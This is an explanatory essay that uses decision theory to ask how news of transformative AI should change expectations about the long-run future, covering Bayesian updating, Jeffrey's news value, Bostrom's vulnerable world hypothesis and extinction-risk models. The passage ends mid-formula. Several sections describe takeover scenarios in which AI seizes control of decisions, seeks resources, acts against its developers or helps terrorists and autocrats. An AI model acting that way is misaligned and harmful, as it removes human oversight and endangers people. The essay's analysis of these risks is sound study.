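# How news of a transformative technology should change expectations about the long-run future

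## What it means for news to change an expectation

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change the course of civilisation at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Advanced artificial intelligence is currently the main candidate. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, names it alongside nuclear weapons and synthetic biology as a source of very significant risk to humanity. These technologies also give people hope for a much larger and better future, and people who expect one of them to arrive disagree about whether to be glad.

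Their disagreement concerns the long-run future, meaning everything that happens after the next few centuries, including how long civilisation lasts, how large it grows and how good it is. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about values, but some of it comes from imprecision about what makes news good or bad. Decision theory, the study of how to reason and choose under uncertainty, has exact definitions that help with this last part.

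Suppose Ruth learns that a transformative technology, T, will arrive within her lifetime. She does not know what people will do with it. She already had some view, perhaps a vague one, of how the long-run future would go, and now she has to decide whether to expect a better future than she did before, a worse one, or much the same.

### How evidence moves a probability

Yesterday Ruth had some degree of confidence that T was coming. Past frequencies could not have determined how confident she was, because T has never arrived before. Ahmed makes the same point in *Evidential Decision Theory* about Red Cadeaux, a racehorse who entered the 2011 Melbourne Cup without ever having run that race or met Dunaden, another of the runners. A bettor could still be more or less confident that Red Cadeaux would win. Decision theorists call such confidence subjective probability, and a *prior* is the probability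 someone gives to a claim before the news arrives.

Bayes' rule tells her how to revise a prior. Write P(T) for Ruth's prior that T will arrive, E for some piece of evidence, and P(T | E) for the probability of T given that evidence. Then

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, which sets P(T | E) equal to the probability of T and E together divided by the probability of E. In practice the odds form is easier to use: the new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the evidence if T is coming divided by its probability if T is not. Suppose Ruth's prior is 50%, or odds of 1:1, and a laboratory demonstrates a prototype. If she judges the demonstration three times as likely if T is coming as if it is not, her odds become 3:1, a probability of 75%. Had she started at 90%, the same demonstration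 would have raised her odds from 9:1 to 27:1, but her probability only to about 96%.

Most real news, like the prototype, leaves some doubt. But the arithmetic is simplest when the news raises her probability for T to 100%, so that case comes first.

### What the future is worth with T and without it

The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Ahmed's horse race, a 75% chance of a result worth 8 to the bettor, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 6, while a 25% chance of a result worth 10 has an expected value of 2.5. Ruth can do the same calculation for the future of civilisation if she is willing to assign probabilities and values to the possible outcomes.

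The numbers below are invented for this example. "Catastrophe" means extinction, or a collapse that leaves nothing of value. "Modest long survival" means that civilisation lasts but stays at roughly its present scale. The two vast futures are equally large, but one goes very well and the other is full of suffering or under permanent tyranny.

| Outcome | Value | Probability with T | Probability without T | Probability before the news, at a 50% prior for T |
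|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0 | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Modest long survival | 10 | 45% | 84% | 64.5% |
| Vast and good | 100 | 30% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Vast and bad | −100 | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| **Expected value of the future** | | **29.5** | **12.4** | **20.95** |

The two main totals come out as follows:

With T: 0.20 × 0 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.30 × 100 + 0.05 × (−100) = 29.5

Without T: 0.10 × 0 + 0.84 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.01 × (−100) = 12.4

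In this example, T doubles the chance of extinction or collapse and makes the vast bad future five times as likely, but it still raises the expected value of the future by 17.1 points. The extra chance of the vast good future adds 25 points, while the extra chance of the vast bad future subtracts 4 and the smaller chance of modest survival subtracts 3.9. Someone who looked only at the dangers would wrongly conclude that T lowers the expected value, and someone who looked only at the benefits would make the opposite mistake in an example with large enough dangers.

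*Existential catastrophe* means human extinction or another permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth. Greaves includes a permanent totalitarian takeover that leaves most future people in misery, so the term covers the table's vast and bad row as well as its first row.

Decision theorists define numbers such as Ruth's "value of 10" through gambles, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates with a choice of holidays. If Ruth puts extinction at 0, the vast good future at 100 and modest survival at 10, then she is indifferent between modest survival for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the vast good future and a 90% chance of extinction. Putting the vast bad future at −100 commits her to the stronger view that a coin flip between the two vast futures is exactly as good as extinction. Many people would refuse one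 or both of those trades, and with other values the same probabilities can lead to the opposite verdict. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 50 to every row would leave the gap between the two totals at 17.1.

### Why good news has a bad counterpart

In 1965, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a version of decision theory in which any claim about the world can be more or less desirable, whether or not anyone can make it true. Leonard Savage, another founder of the field, suggested to him that a claim's desirability is its news value, or how much a person would welcome learning that it is true. According to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), this has become the standard reading.

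Jeffrey's central rule concerns claims of the form "A or B", where A and B cannot both be true. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, writes it this way:

Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A | A or B) + Des(B) × P(B | A or B)

The desirability of "A or B" is the average of the desirabilities of A and B, each weighted by its probability given that one of them is true. Suppose a letter tells Ruth that she has won either a car or a toaster. The letter is worse news than winning the car and better news than winning the toaster, and if the toaster is much more likely, it is only slightly better news than the toaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name Averaging for the condition that "A or B" must rank between A and B, and describes it as the distinguishing rationality condition of Jeffrey's theory.

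Now put T for A and not-T for B. "T or not-T" is true whatever happens, so hearing it is no news at all, and Jeffrey gave it a desirability of zero. Write N for news value, measured as the expected value of the future after learning something minus the expected value before. The rule becomes

P(T) × N(T) + P(not-T) × N(not-T) = 0

Ruth gives both T and not-T positive probability, so the two products can cancel only if the news values have opposite signs or are both zero. So if learning T is good news, learning not-T must be bad news.

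This rule sounds trivial, but people easily break it. Someone may welcome T for the diseases it could cure and then, on hearing that T has failed, feel relieved about the dangers it would have brought. Each reaction makes sense on its own because it considers only the benefits or only the dangers, but T's arrival and its failure cannot both be good news overall. A writer who treats the arrival of a technology as a disaster should also conclude that its failure to arrive would be good news, and an enthusiast should conclude that it would be bad news.

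In the worked example, Ruth's expected value before the news at a 50% prior is halfway between the two totals, at 20.95. Learning T takes it to 29.5, so the news is worth +8.55. Learning not-T takes it to 12.4, a change of −8.55. The two changes match in size only because she thought T and not-T equally likely. If her prior for T is 90%, she starts at 0.9 × 29.5 + 0.1 × 12.4 = 27.79. Learning T is now worth only +1.71, because she had already counted on most of what it brings, while learning not-T would cost her 15.39. In general, with a prior of p,

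N(T) = (1 − p) × (value with T − value without T)

The prototype raised Ruth's probability from 50% to 75%, half the distance to certainty, so it raised her expectation by half as much as full confirmation would have, or about 4.28.

As p approaches 100%, the news value of T shrinks towards zero. Jeffrey concluded that a person cannot desire something she already believes to be true, an idea that *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* traces back to Plato's *Symposium*. But Schwarz points out that the zero depends on the choice of scale. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one worth +1 and the other −1, and someone learns that she is in the worse one. If she keeps her old scale, her world is now worth −1. If she resets the scale so that whatever she is certain of counts as zero, it is worth 0, though nothing about the world has improved. Either scale is legitimate, and the errors come from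 switching between them without noticing.

Two people could accept every number in Ruth's table but start with different priors for T, one of 50% and the other of 90%. After hearing that T will happen, both expect a future worth 29.5. The news pleases the first person more because it surprises them more, although both agree about what T does. Someone who says that the news "changes little" might therefore mean that T was already expected, or might be making the very different claim that T makes little difference to the future.

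Bad news can also be worth having. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proves that learning something for free before making a choice never lowers the expected value of that choice. The person choosing can pick the best act for each possible answer instead of one act for all of them. Ruth may hope that a report on T contains nothing alarming and still be right to read it before she votes on a law to regulate T.

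### Learning that T will happen and making it happen

A fact can be bad news without being a bad thing to bring about, so nothing so far bears on what Ruth should do if she could hasten or stop T. *Causal and evidential approaches*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, gives the example of learning that a friend is in hospital. The news makes it more likely that the friend has a broken leg, but the hospital did not break it, and a friend with a broken leg ought to be in hospital.

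With T, the gap can be in the opposite direction. Suppose the world's institutions are either sound or weak, and Ruth thinks each is equally likely. T has an 80% chance of arriving if they are sound and a 20% chance if they are weak, because only well-run societies can sustain the research it needs. Suppose also that T makes the future somewhat worse in both cases, lowering its value from 40.4 to 36.5 under sound institutions and from 5.4 to 1.5 under weak ones.

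If Ruth learns that T will arrive, she becomes 80% confident that institutions are sound, and the future is worth 0.8 × 36.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 29.5. If she learns that it will not, she becomes 80% confident that they are weak, and the future is worth 0.2 × 40.4 + 0.8 × 5.4 = 12.4. These are the same totals as in the table, so the news that T will arrive still raises the expected value of the future by 8.55. But forcing T through without changing institutions makes the future worse by 3.9. A table of outcomes with and without T is therefore not enough to decide whether to build it, because it doesn't show how much of the difference T causes and how much comes from what T's arrival indicates about institutions.

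Two schools of decision theory treat this gap differently. *Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by their news value. Ahmed, who defends it, writes, "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." *Causal decision theory* ranks acts by how much good the agent can expect them to bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls the first quality auspiciousness and the second efficacy, and favors efficacy when the two conflict.

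Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* identifies where the formulas of evidential and causal decision theory differ. Let K stand for the things an act cannot influence, which in Ruth's case is the state of the institutions. Evidential decision theory weights each possible K by its probability given that the agent performs the act, P(K | act), while causal decision theory uses the unconditional probability, P(K). On the causal formula, forcing T through is worth 0.5 × 36.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 19.0 and blocking it is worth 22.9, so Ruth should block it.

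The evidential answer depends on what the evidence is. Ruth learns a good deal about institutions from reading that T will arrive, but she may learn nothing about them from her own decision to force it through, in which case the evidential formula also gives 19.0 against 22.9. The theories disagree only when the choice is itself evidence about institutions. For example, a government's decision to build T might reflect how well its own institutions work.

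Smoking is a more everyday case. In the 1950s tobacco companies promoted the idea that smoking does not cause cancer, and that some people carry genes which cause both cancer and the desire to smoke. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works out what someone who believes this should do under each theory. Suppose he values smoking without cancer at 1, having neither at 0, smoking with cancer at −9, and cancer without smoking at −10. He thinks he has an 80% chance of cancer if he smokes and a 20% chance if he does not. The news that he smokes is then worth −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7, and the news that he does not is worth −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2, so it seems he should stop under evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist replies that he either has the genes or lacks them, that smoking makes him better off by 1 in both cases, and that he should therefore carry on, given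 his (false) beliefs.

David Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, called the evidential advice "an irrational policy of managing the news". Jeffrey, as quoted by Gallow, had written that there is no real difference between preferring something as news and preferring it as an act, "for you make the news". Some defenders of the evidential theory try to remove the conflict instead. They argue that the smoker can already feel how much he wants a cigarette and has learned from that desire whatever there is to learn about his genes, so lighting up adds no further bad news. Gallow answers that people do not always know their own desires so clearly, and may not know how those desires will settle their choice. That seems right, but it does not answer the defence for people who do know these things. Philosophers have argued over cases of this kind for more than fifty years without reaching a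 consensus.

The distinction also affects how the field defines its terms. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, and an "existential eucatastrophe" as an event that causes a correspondingly large gain. With a 90% prior for T, Ruth's expected value falls by more than half, from 27.79 to 12.4, when she reads that T will not arrive, but her reading the report destroys nothing. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean events that themselves cause the loss, and they mean objective probabilities rather than one person's confidence. Greaves favours a definition that uses "imaging", which means supposing that an event happens while keeping the rest of the world as close as possible to how it is. Under such a definition, an event does not count as a catastrophe just because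 it is a symptom of trouble. Greaves concedes that her argument for this definition is not conclusive.

While Ruth is only learning about T, she doesn't need to choose between the two theories, since they agree on how good or bad the news is and disagree about acts. How she should revise her expectations depends on how much better or worse the future is with T than without it, and on how much of that difference she had already expected. Pessimists think T makes ruin, or a bad order that nobody can later undo, so much more likely that she should lower her expectations. Optimists think T opens up enough good, or removes enough older dangers, that she should raise them. Others think she should hardly change them, either because she should have expected something like T all along or because it will matter less to the far future than it now appears to. Some deny that any definite revision is justified,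 because she has no adequate basis for filling in the table.

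## The view that the news should lower expectations

Pessimists fill in Ruth's table with different numbers. In her own table, the future with T scores 17.1 points higher than the future without it. If T made catastrophe more likely but left the relative probabilities of the surviving futures unchanged, the probability of catastrophe with T would have to rise from 20% to about 66% before the news lowered expectations. A much smaller change is enough if T makes permanent tyranny or mass suffering more likely. Moving 8.6 percentage points of probability from the vast good future to the vast bad one would cancel the advantage.

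The strongest pessimistic case combines the risk of ruin with the risk of permanent tyranny. A civilisation that keeps inventing has to survive every invention, because a single failure can be permanent. Some measures that would protect it from ruin would also make a permanent tyranny easier to set up.

### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray balls are inventions that do moderate harm or have both good and bad effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and they cannot uninvent a technology.

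His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But suppose it had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass. Sooner or later some people would have used the method to destroy cities.

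Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly condemn. The world also has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are involved. Finally, people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

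| Type of vulnerability | How devastation comes about | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause it | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors have incentives to use a devastating capability | An arms race in which whoever strikes first survives |
| Type 2b | A great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
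| Type 0 | People go ahead with a technology because they don't know about a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

The early nuclear tests came close to being an example of the last type. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this in 1945. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a new thermonuclear bomb would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in it would not contribute to the explosion. As Bostrom says, it was lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation rather than the one about igniting the atmosphere.

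In principle, people could escape a vulnerable world by restricting technology, changing human motives, policing much more effectively, or establishing effective global governance. Bostrom expects little from the first two. Stopping all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, although it can make sense to avoid particular lines of research. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. Depending on the invention, devastating civilisation could take one attacker or thousands, so halving the number of willing attackers helps only in the narrow range of cases where there would be enough before the reduction but too few after it.

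The remaining options are policing and global governance. In one imagined system, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the feeds for preparations for mass murder. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would stop states from using a devastating technology on each other. Bostrom does not claim that either would be desirable overall, since surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion and the wrong ideology could take over a world government. For Ruth, this means that protecting against the outcome in the first row of her table may make the outcome in the last row more likely, and that is where an increase of a few percentage points does the most damage.

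The hypothesis is weaker than it first appears. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That would be the worst disaster in recorded history, but civilisation might recover within a few centuries, and the long-run future might then be much the same. A pessimist about the long run needs another version that Bostrom defines, in which the default result is an existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the main hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

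### Turning the urn into an update

The urn as it stands gives Ruth no probabilities, but she can add some. Suppose that some fixed but unknown share of inventions is dangerous, meaning able to destroy civilisation but not certain to. Before looking at history, she treats every share between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is a uniform prior. If k of the first n inventions turn out to be dangerous, her new estimate of the share is

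(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After 100 harmless inventions, she puts the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1/102, or just under 1%. If it is dangerous but civilisation survives, her estimate for the one after that rises to 2/103, or about 1.9%. Her estimate of the chance of at least one dangerous invention among the next hundred rises from about 50% to about 75%.

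The arrival of a dangerous technology is then bad news both because people have to survive the technology and because its arrival is evidence that the urn contains more danger than Ruth had thought.

Ruth's estimate roughly doubles because she is assumed to start out knowing almost nothing about how often inventions are dangerous. The number of harmless inventions she has seen hardly affects the doubling. After 10,000 of them her estimate would be far lower, but one dangerous invention would still roughly double it. If she had instead started with knowledge equivalent to seeing a thousand earlier inventions, ten of them dangerous, her estimate after a hundred harmless ones would be 0.91%, and a dangerous one would raise it only to 1.00%.

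The calculation also assumes that the share stays fixed and that each draw is independent. Real inventions come in linked sequences, and Bostrom suggests picturing strings between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others with it. Inventions may be getting more powerful, in which case Ruth can infer little about the next century from a long record of harmless ploughs and looms. The calculation also depends on what counts as one invention.

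Another problem is that only survivors keep records. Suppose that 2% of inventions are dangerous and that each dangerous one has a 50% chance of destroying the civilisation that draws it. Half of the dangerous inventions then leave nobody to record them, so only about 1% of recorded inventions are dangerous. Someone relying on these records would underestimate the danger by about half. If the dangerous inventions were true black balls, which always destroy the civilisation that draws them, the estimate would be zero however many the urn contained. Philosophers disagree about how survivors should correct for this.

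### The forecasts after 1945

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a dangerous invention that people have so far survived, and several well-informed observers did not expect them to. In "The Future of Mankind", an essay written around 1950, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. He saw world government as the only alternative to the other two (Japan Times, 2016). More than six million people heard him repeat the warning on BBC radio in December 1954, according to McMaster University's *Man's Peril*. His view had not softened by 1967, when he wrote in *Last Essay* that it was "practically certain" that the next serious war would exterminate the human race.

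In a 1960 speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the novelist and former government scientist C. P. Snow said that a dozen or more states could equip themselves with nuclear bombs in perhaps six years. He called it a statistical truth that if enough states made enough bombs, some would go off "through accident, or folly, or madness", and he said this would happen within ten years at most.

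Neither Russell's nor Snow's prediction came true by its deadline. Nuclear arsenals did grow, to a peak of 70,000 warheads in 1986, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and only nine states had them when Bostrom wrote. No world government formed.

The peaceful end of the Cold War is strong evidence against the judgment of people who were sure of nuclear war, but only weak evidence against the judgment of people who thought it might well happen. Suppose Ruth thinks two views are equally likely, one that the Cold War had a 50% chance of ending in nuclear war and another that the chance was negligible. Peace was twice as likely on the second view, so her confidence in the first should fall from 50% to 33%. If the first view had instead put the chance of war at 95%, her confidence in it should have fallen to about 5%.

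The survivors' problem matters less here than with a true black ball. Most nuclear wars would have left plenty of people to record them, and the accidental explosions that Snow expected certainly would have, so the absence of such events is evidence. Only the war of extermination that Russell feared would have left nobody to record it.

Near misses are evidence of how dangerous the period was, but experts interpret them differently. Bostrom cites Lundgren's estimate, based on a dataset of near misses, that the superpowers had less than a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between a third and a half. The scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability was always very low.

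It also matters why the peace lasted. Suggestions in UnHerd for what Russell failed to foresee include the collapse of Soviet communism and the deterrent effect of mutually assured destruction. Deterrence was partly a success of human prudence, but it also depended on each side being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure ability to do this. Missile submarines were especially useful because an attacker could hardly hope to destroy them all at once. Bostrom argues that mutual fear could easily have led to all-out war if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The stability of deterrence therefore depended partly on physical facts that nobody chose.

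### Natural and human-made risk

Another way to judge how much risk technology adds is to compare it with the dangers people faced without it. The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known comparison in 2020. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that he put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with about 10 percentage points of that from transformative AI, although Ord's subject is existential catastrophe more broadly. He put all natural risks together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at only about 1 in 10,000 per century.

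The estimate of natural risk is better supported. Humans have existed for roughly 3,000 centuries, and a natural risk of even 1 in 1,000 per century would have given them only about a 5% chance of lasting that long. This record may also understate the risk, because only survivors can look back on it, but other species provide a check. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. If Ord is right, human-made risk is now more than a thousand times as large as natural risk, and nearly all of it comes from technologies at most a few generations old.

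The human-made figure has no comparable record behind it. It is one careful person's judgement, and other people's judgements vary widely. Growiec and Prettner collect estimates of the probability that AI causes extinction, which range from zero (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). In February 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9% on average, with about 8 percentage points of that from AI. That average may be too low, because forecasters would face no penalty for wrongly predicting survival if humanity went extinct.

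Ord's figure already allows for the possibility that transformative AI never comes. Suppose Ruth accepts his 10% estimate of the risk from AI and had thought that transformative AI had an even chance of arriving by 2100. She must then put the risk from it at about 20% if it does arrive. Learning that it will arrive raises her estimate of total risk from about 17% to about 27%. The increase is 10 points rather than 20 because her earlier estimate already included the other 10.

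### A model of growth and extinction

Someone might accept a risk of this size in exchange for great wealth. Growiec and Prettner built an economic model to find out when that would be reasonable. They define transformative AI as AI that enables machines to do every economically valuable task better than people can. They assume that it would take over most important decisions, because firms and armies that kept slow human decision-makers would lose to rivals that did not, and because AI systems trained to succeed at many different tasks would tend to seek resources and control. In the model, the takeover is irreversible and a single AI system is in charge.

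The outcome then depends on that system's goals. In the best scenario, "cornucopia", its goals fit human flourishing perfectly, and it runs a fully automated economy for people's benefit. Growth could approach the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. In other scenarios its goals do not fit, and extinction may follow immediately or come later, after a chance event or once the AI gains some new capability. Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they regard the total risk as higher than the one they model.

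They compare these scenarios from the position of a planner who acts for all of humanity. The planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, even if it were already low. If nobody can eliminate the risk, the planner would often prefer not to develop the technology.

The result depends on how much extra wealth can improve wellbeing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future without transformative AI is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and cornucopia is worth 125, because even unlimited wealth can improve a life only so far. The gamble is then worth taking only if the risk of extinction is below 20%. If cornucopia were worth 10,000, the planner would accept a risk of up to 99%. Growiec and Prettner use a realistic level of risk aversion, and their result can fail only if wellbeing at a given moment can increase without limit. Even then, the planner would pay heavily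 for safety.

If the planner would rather not develop the technology, its arrival is bad news by the planner's own standard. I put less weight on the exact result than on the pessimist's assumptions, because someone who doubts that AI would take over, or who cares about how many people live in the future as well as how rich they are, could accept the same reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion.

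### Technological adolescence

Some people who are building advanced AI describe its dangers in similar terms. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published a 20,000-word warning, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026). It begins with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says the one question she would ask an alien civilisation is how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself.

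Amodei asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appear. They might pursue hostile goals of their own, help terrorists, help a dictator or a company seize power, put vast numbers of people out of work, or change the world too quickly for it to stay stable. The terrorism risk he describes is close to a Type 1 vulnerability. Few people who could release a plague want to, because people with the necessary training usually have stable personalities and promising careers. An AI system that guides an angry and unskilled person through each step would remove that protection.

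Amodei also gives reasons to fear the vast bad future. Present-day autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and many people will refuse orders they find too inhumane. An autocrat with enough AI would not face that limit, and one country with a large lead in AI might impose its rule on all the others. Amodei does not think anyone can simply stop developing AI, because he argues that authoritarian states would carry on if the democracies paused.

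Although he shares the pessimists' premise, he thinks that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, and he expects a hugely better world afterwards. His comparison with adolescence is hopeful, since most adolescents grow up. It also fits the time of perils hypothesis, in which risk falls to a very low level once civilisation is through the dangerous period. He imagines thousands of worlds facing the same test, but nobody has observed any of them, so the image provides no survival rate (the argument about the Great Filter concerns whether the apparent silence of the universe provides one). He also heads a company that builds this technology, which gives him an obvious interest in believing that it can end well.

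### Inventions that protect

The urn analogy leaves out the fact that some inventions protect people from other inventions. Vaccines limit epidemics, better monitoring catches them sooner, and a civilisation that can deflect asteroids has removed a danger that no earlier one could prevent. If protective inventions keep up with destructive ones, the total risk need not rise, however many dangerous inventions appear.

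Bostrom accepts part of this, and recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that each defence is ready before the weapon it is meant to stop. But he thinks some weapons, possibly including nuclear weapons, may have no adequate defence even at the highest level of technology. Defenders also have to succeed every time. A system that stops 99.9% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once against a thousand independent attempts.

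Biology worries Amodei most, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defenders might keep up or even move ahead if they invest enough. He also allows that AI could help shift the balance in biology towards defenders.

I find this reply convincing for engineered pandemics but much less so as a general rule. Nobody is working to defeat an asteroid defence, and civilisation usually survives a single failure to stop a terrorist and can learn from it. The pessimist's case holds only if a weapon could end civilisation the first time defences fail, or if it appears before there is time to prepare. Bostrom thinks such short notice is quite possible. A surveillance system able to stop a homemade plague would take many years to build, but in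 a bad case people might have only hours or days of warning before they needed it.

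## The view that the news should raise expectations

A world without T still has nuclear weapons and laboratories that can engineer pathogens, and every further century gives someone another chance to use them. Optimists argue that T may end these risks sooner than anything else would, even if T is itself very dangerous. They add that a civilisation that survives T could become far larger than one that never builds it.

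### Risks that build up and risks that come once

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks, which some writers call step risks. A state risk comes from being in a condition, and it accumulates as long as the condition lasts. A planet with no asteroid defence runs a state risk, because a large asteroid is more likely to hit it in the next thousand years than in the next ten. A transition risk comes from moving to a new condition, such as by switching on an untested kind of machine. People run that risk once, however long they waited beforehand.

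Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to companies developing AI. A model already in use might act against its developers' intentions in any month, so a constant 1% monthly danger adds up to about 11% over a year. The danger of training a stronger model depends on how much more capable it is, and the pace of the work makes no difference. Slowing down therefore adds months of state risk and leaves the transition risk where it was, unless people use the extra time to make the transition safer. (Bostrom weighs the same trade-off in a 2026 paper on timing.)

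The extra time might be very valuable. In Gan's main scenario, the risk of irreversibly losing control of AI is 75% under full-speed development and 8% under a policy of doing safety research first. The scenario relies on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

### The arithmetic of a time of perils

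Suppose that civilisation faces a risk r of extinction in every century. It has a probability of 1 − r of surviving one more century, (1 − r)² of surviving two, and so on. The expected number of further centuries is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad takes a simple model from Ord and extends it to the time of perils hypothesis. In Ord's model, civilisation can expect 99 more centuries if the risk is 1% per century, and 4 if it is 20%.

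Suppose Ruth thinks that without T the risk will stay at 1% per century for ever. T brings a risk of 20% this century, but if civilisation survives, the risk is 0.01% in every century afterwards. The expectation is then 0.8 × (1 + 9,999) = 8,000 centuries. If T instead leaves the risk at 20% for ever, the expectation is 4. Write q for the probability that the risk falls. Counting only centuries, T is good news if

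q × 8,000 + (1 − q) × 4 > 99

which is true whenever q is above about 1.2%. Ruth could be 98% sure that T makes the world permanently more dangerous and still have to count its arrival as good news.

The danger in the century when T arrives makes surprisingly little difference to whether T is good news. Even if T brought a 75% risk this century, q would need to be only about 4%. How long the danger lasts and how far it falls matter much more. The table gives the expected number of centuries if the risk eventually falls from 20%, followed in brackets by the smallest q that makes T good news.

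| Length of the dangerous period | Risk then falls to 0.01% per century | Risk then falls to 0.1% | Risk then falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 8,000 (1.2%) | 800 (12%) | 80 (never) |
| 5 centuries | 3,279 (2.9%) | 330 (29%) | 35 (never) |
| 10 centuries | 1,077 (8.9%) | 111 (89%) | 14 (never) |
| 20 centuries | 119 (82%) | 15 (never) | 5 (never) |

A risk of 0.01% equals Ord's estimate of all natural risk, so to reach it, T would have to remove almost every danger that people create, including its own.

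The calculation also assumes that a world without T never becomes safer. Suppose instead that it would face a 1% risk per century for ten centuries and then reach 0.01% by some other route. Its expected future would be about 9,050 centuries, compared with 8,000 with T, so T would be bad news even if Ruth were certain that it would bring safety. The slower route would still be better if it took 22 centuries. The optimist therefore has to show that T is a way to reach safety and that it is close to the only one.

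### Why growth might make the world safer

The economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner make the most developed argument that danger will fall as technology advances. Aschenbrenner summarised it in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a model that contains no economics. The hazard rate δ is the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, and it depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance that no such catastrophe ever happens is e^(−X). Because technology passes through each level once, they can also add up the risk level by level:

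X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

If technology advances twice as fast, civilisation spends half as long in a dangerous stretch and runs half the risk there. So if the cumulative risk is finite, faster progress lowers it. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary burst of speed does no harm. Stopping progress for good makes catastrophe certain, because even a tiny constant hazard adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Each year might then be safer than a year now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

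This model gives no reason to think that the hazard ever falls. A second model supplies one by letting people buy safety. Let x be the share of possible consumption that society keeps, so that 1 − x is the share it gives up for safety. Then

C = A × x and δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

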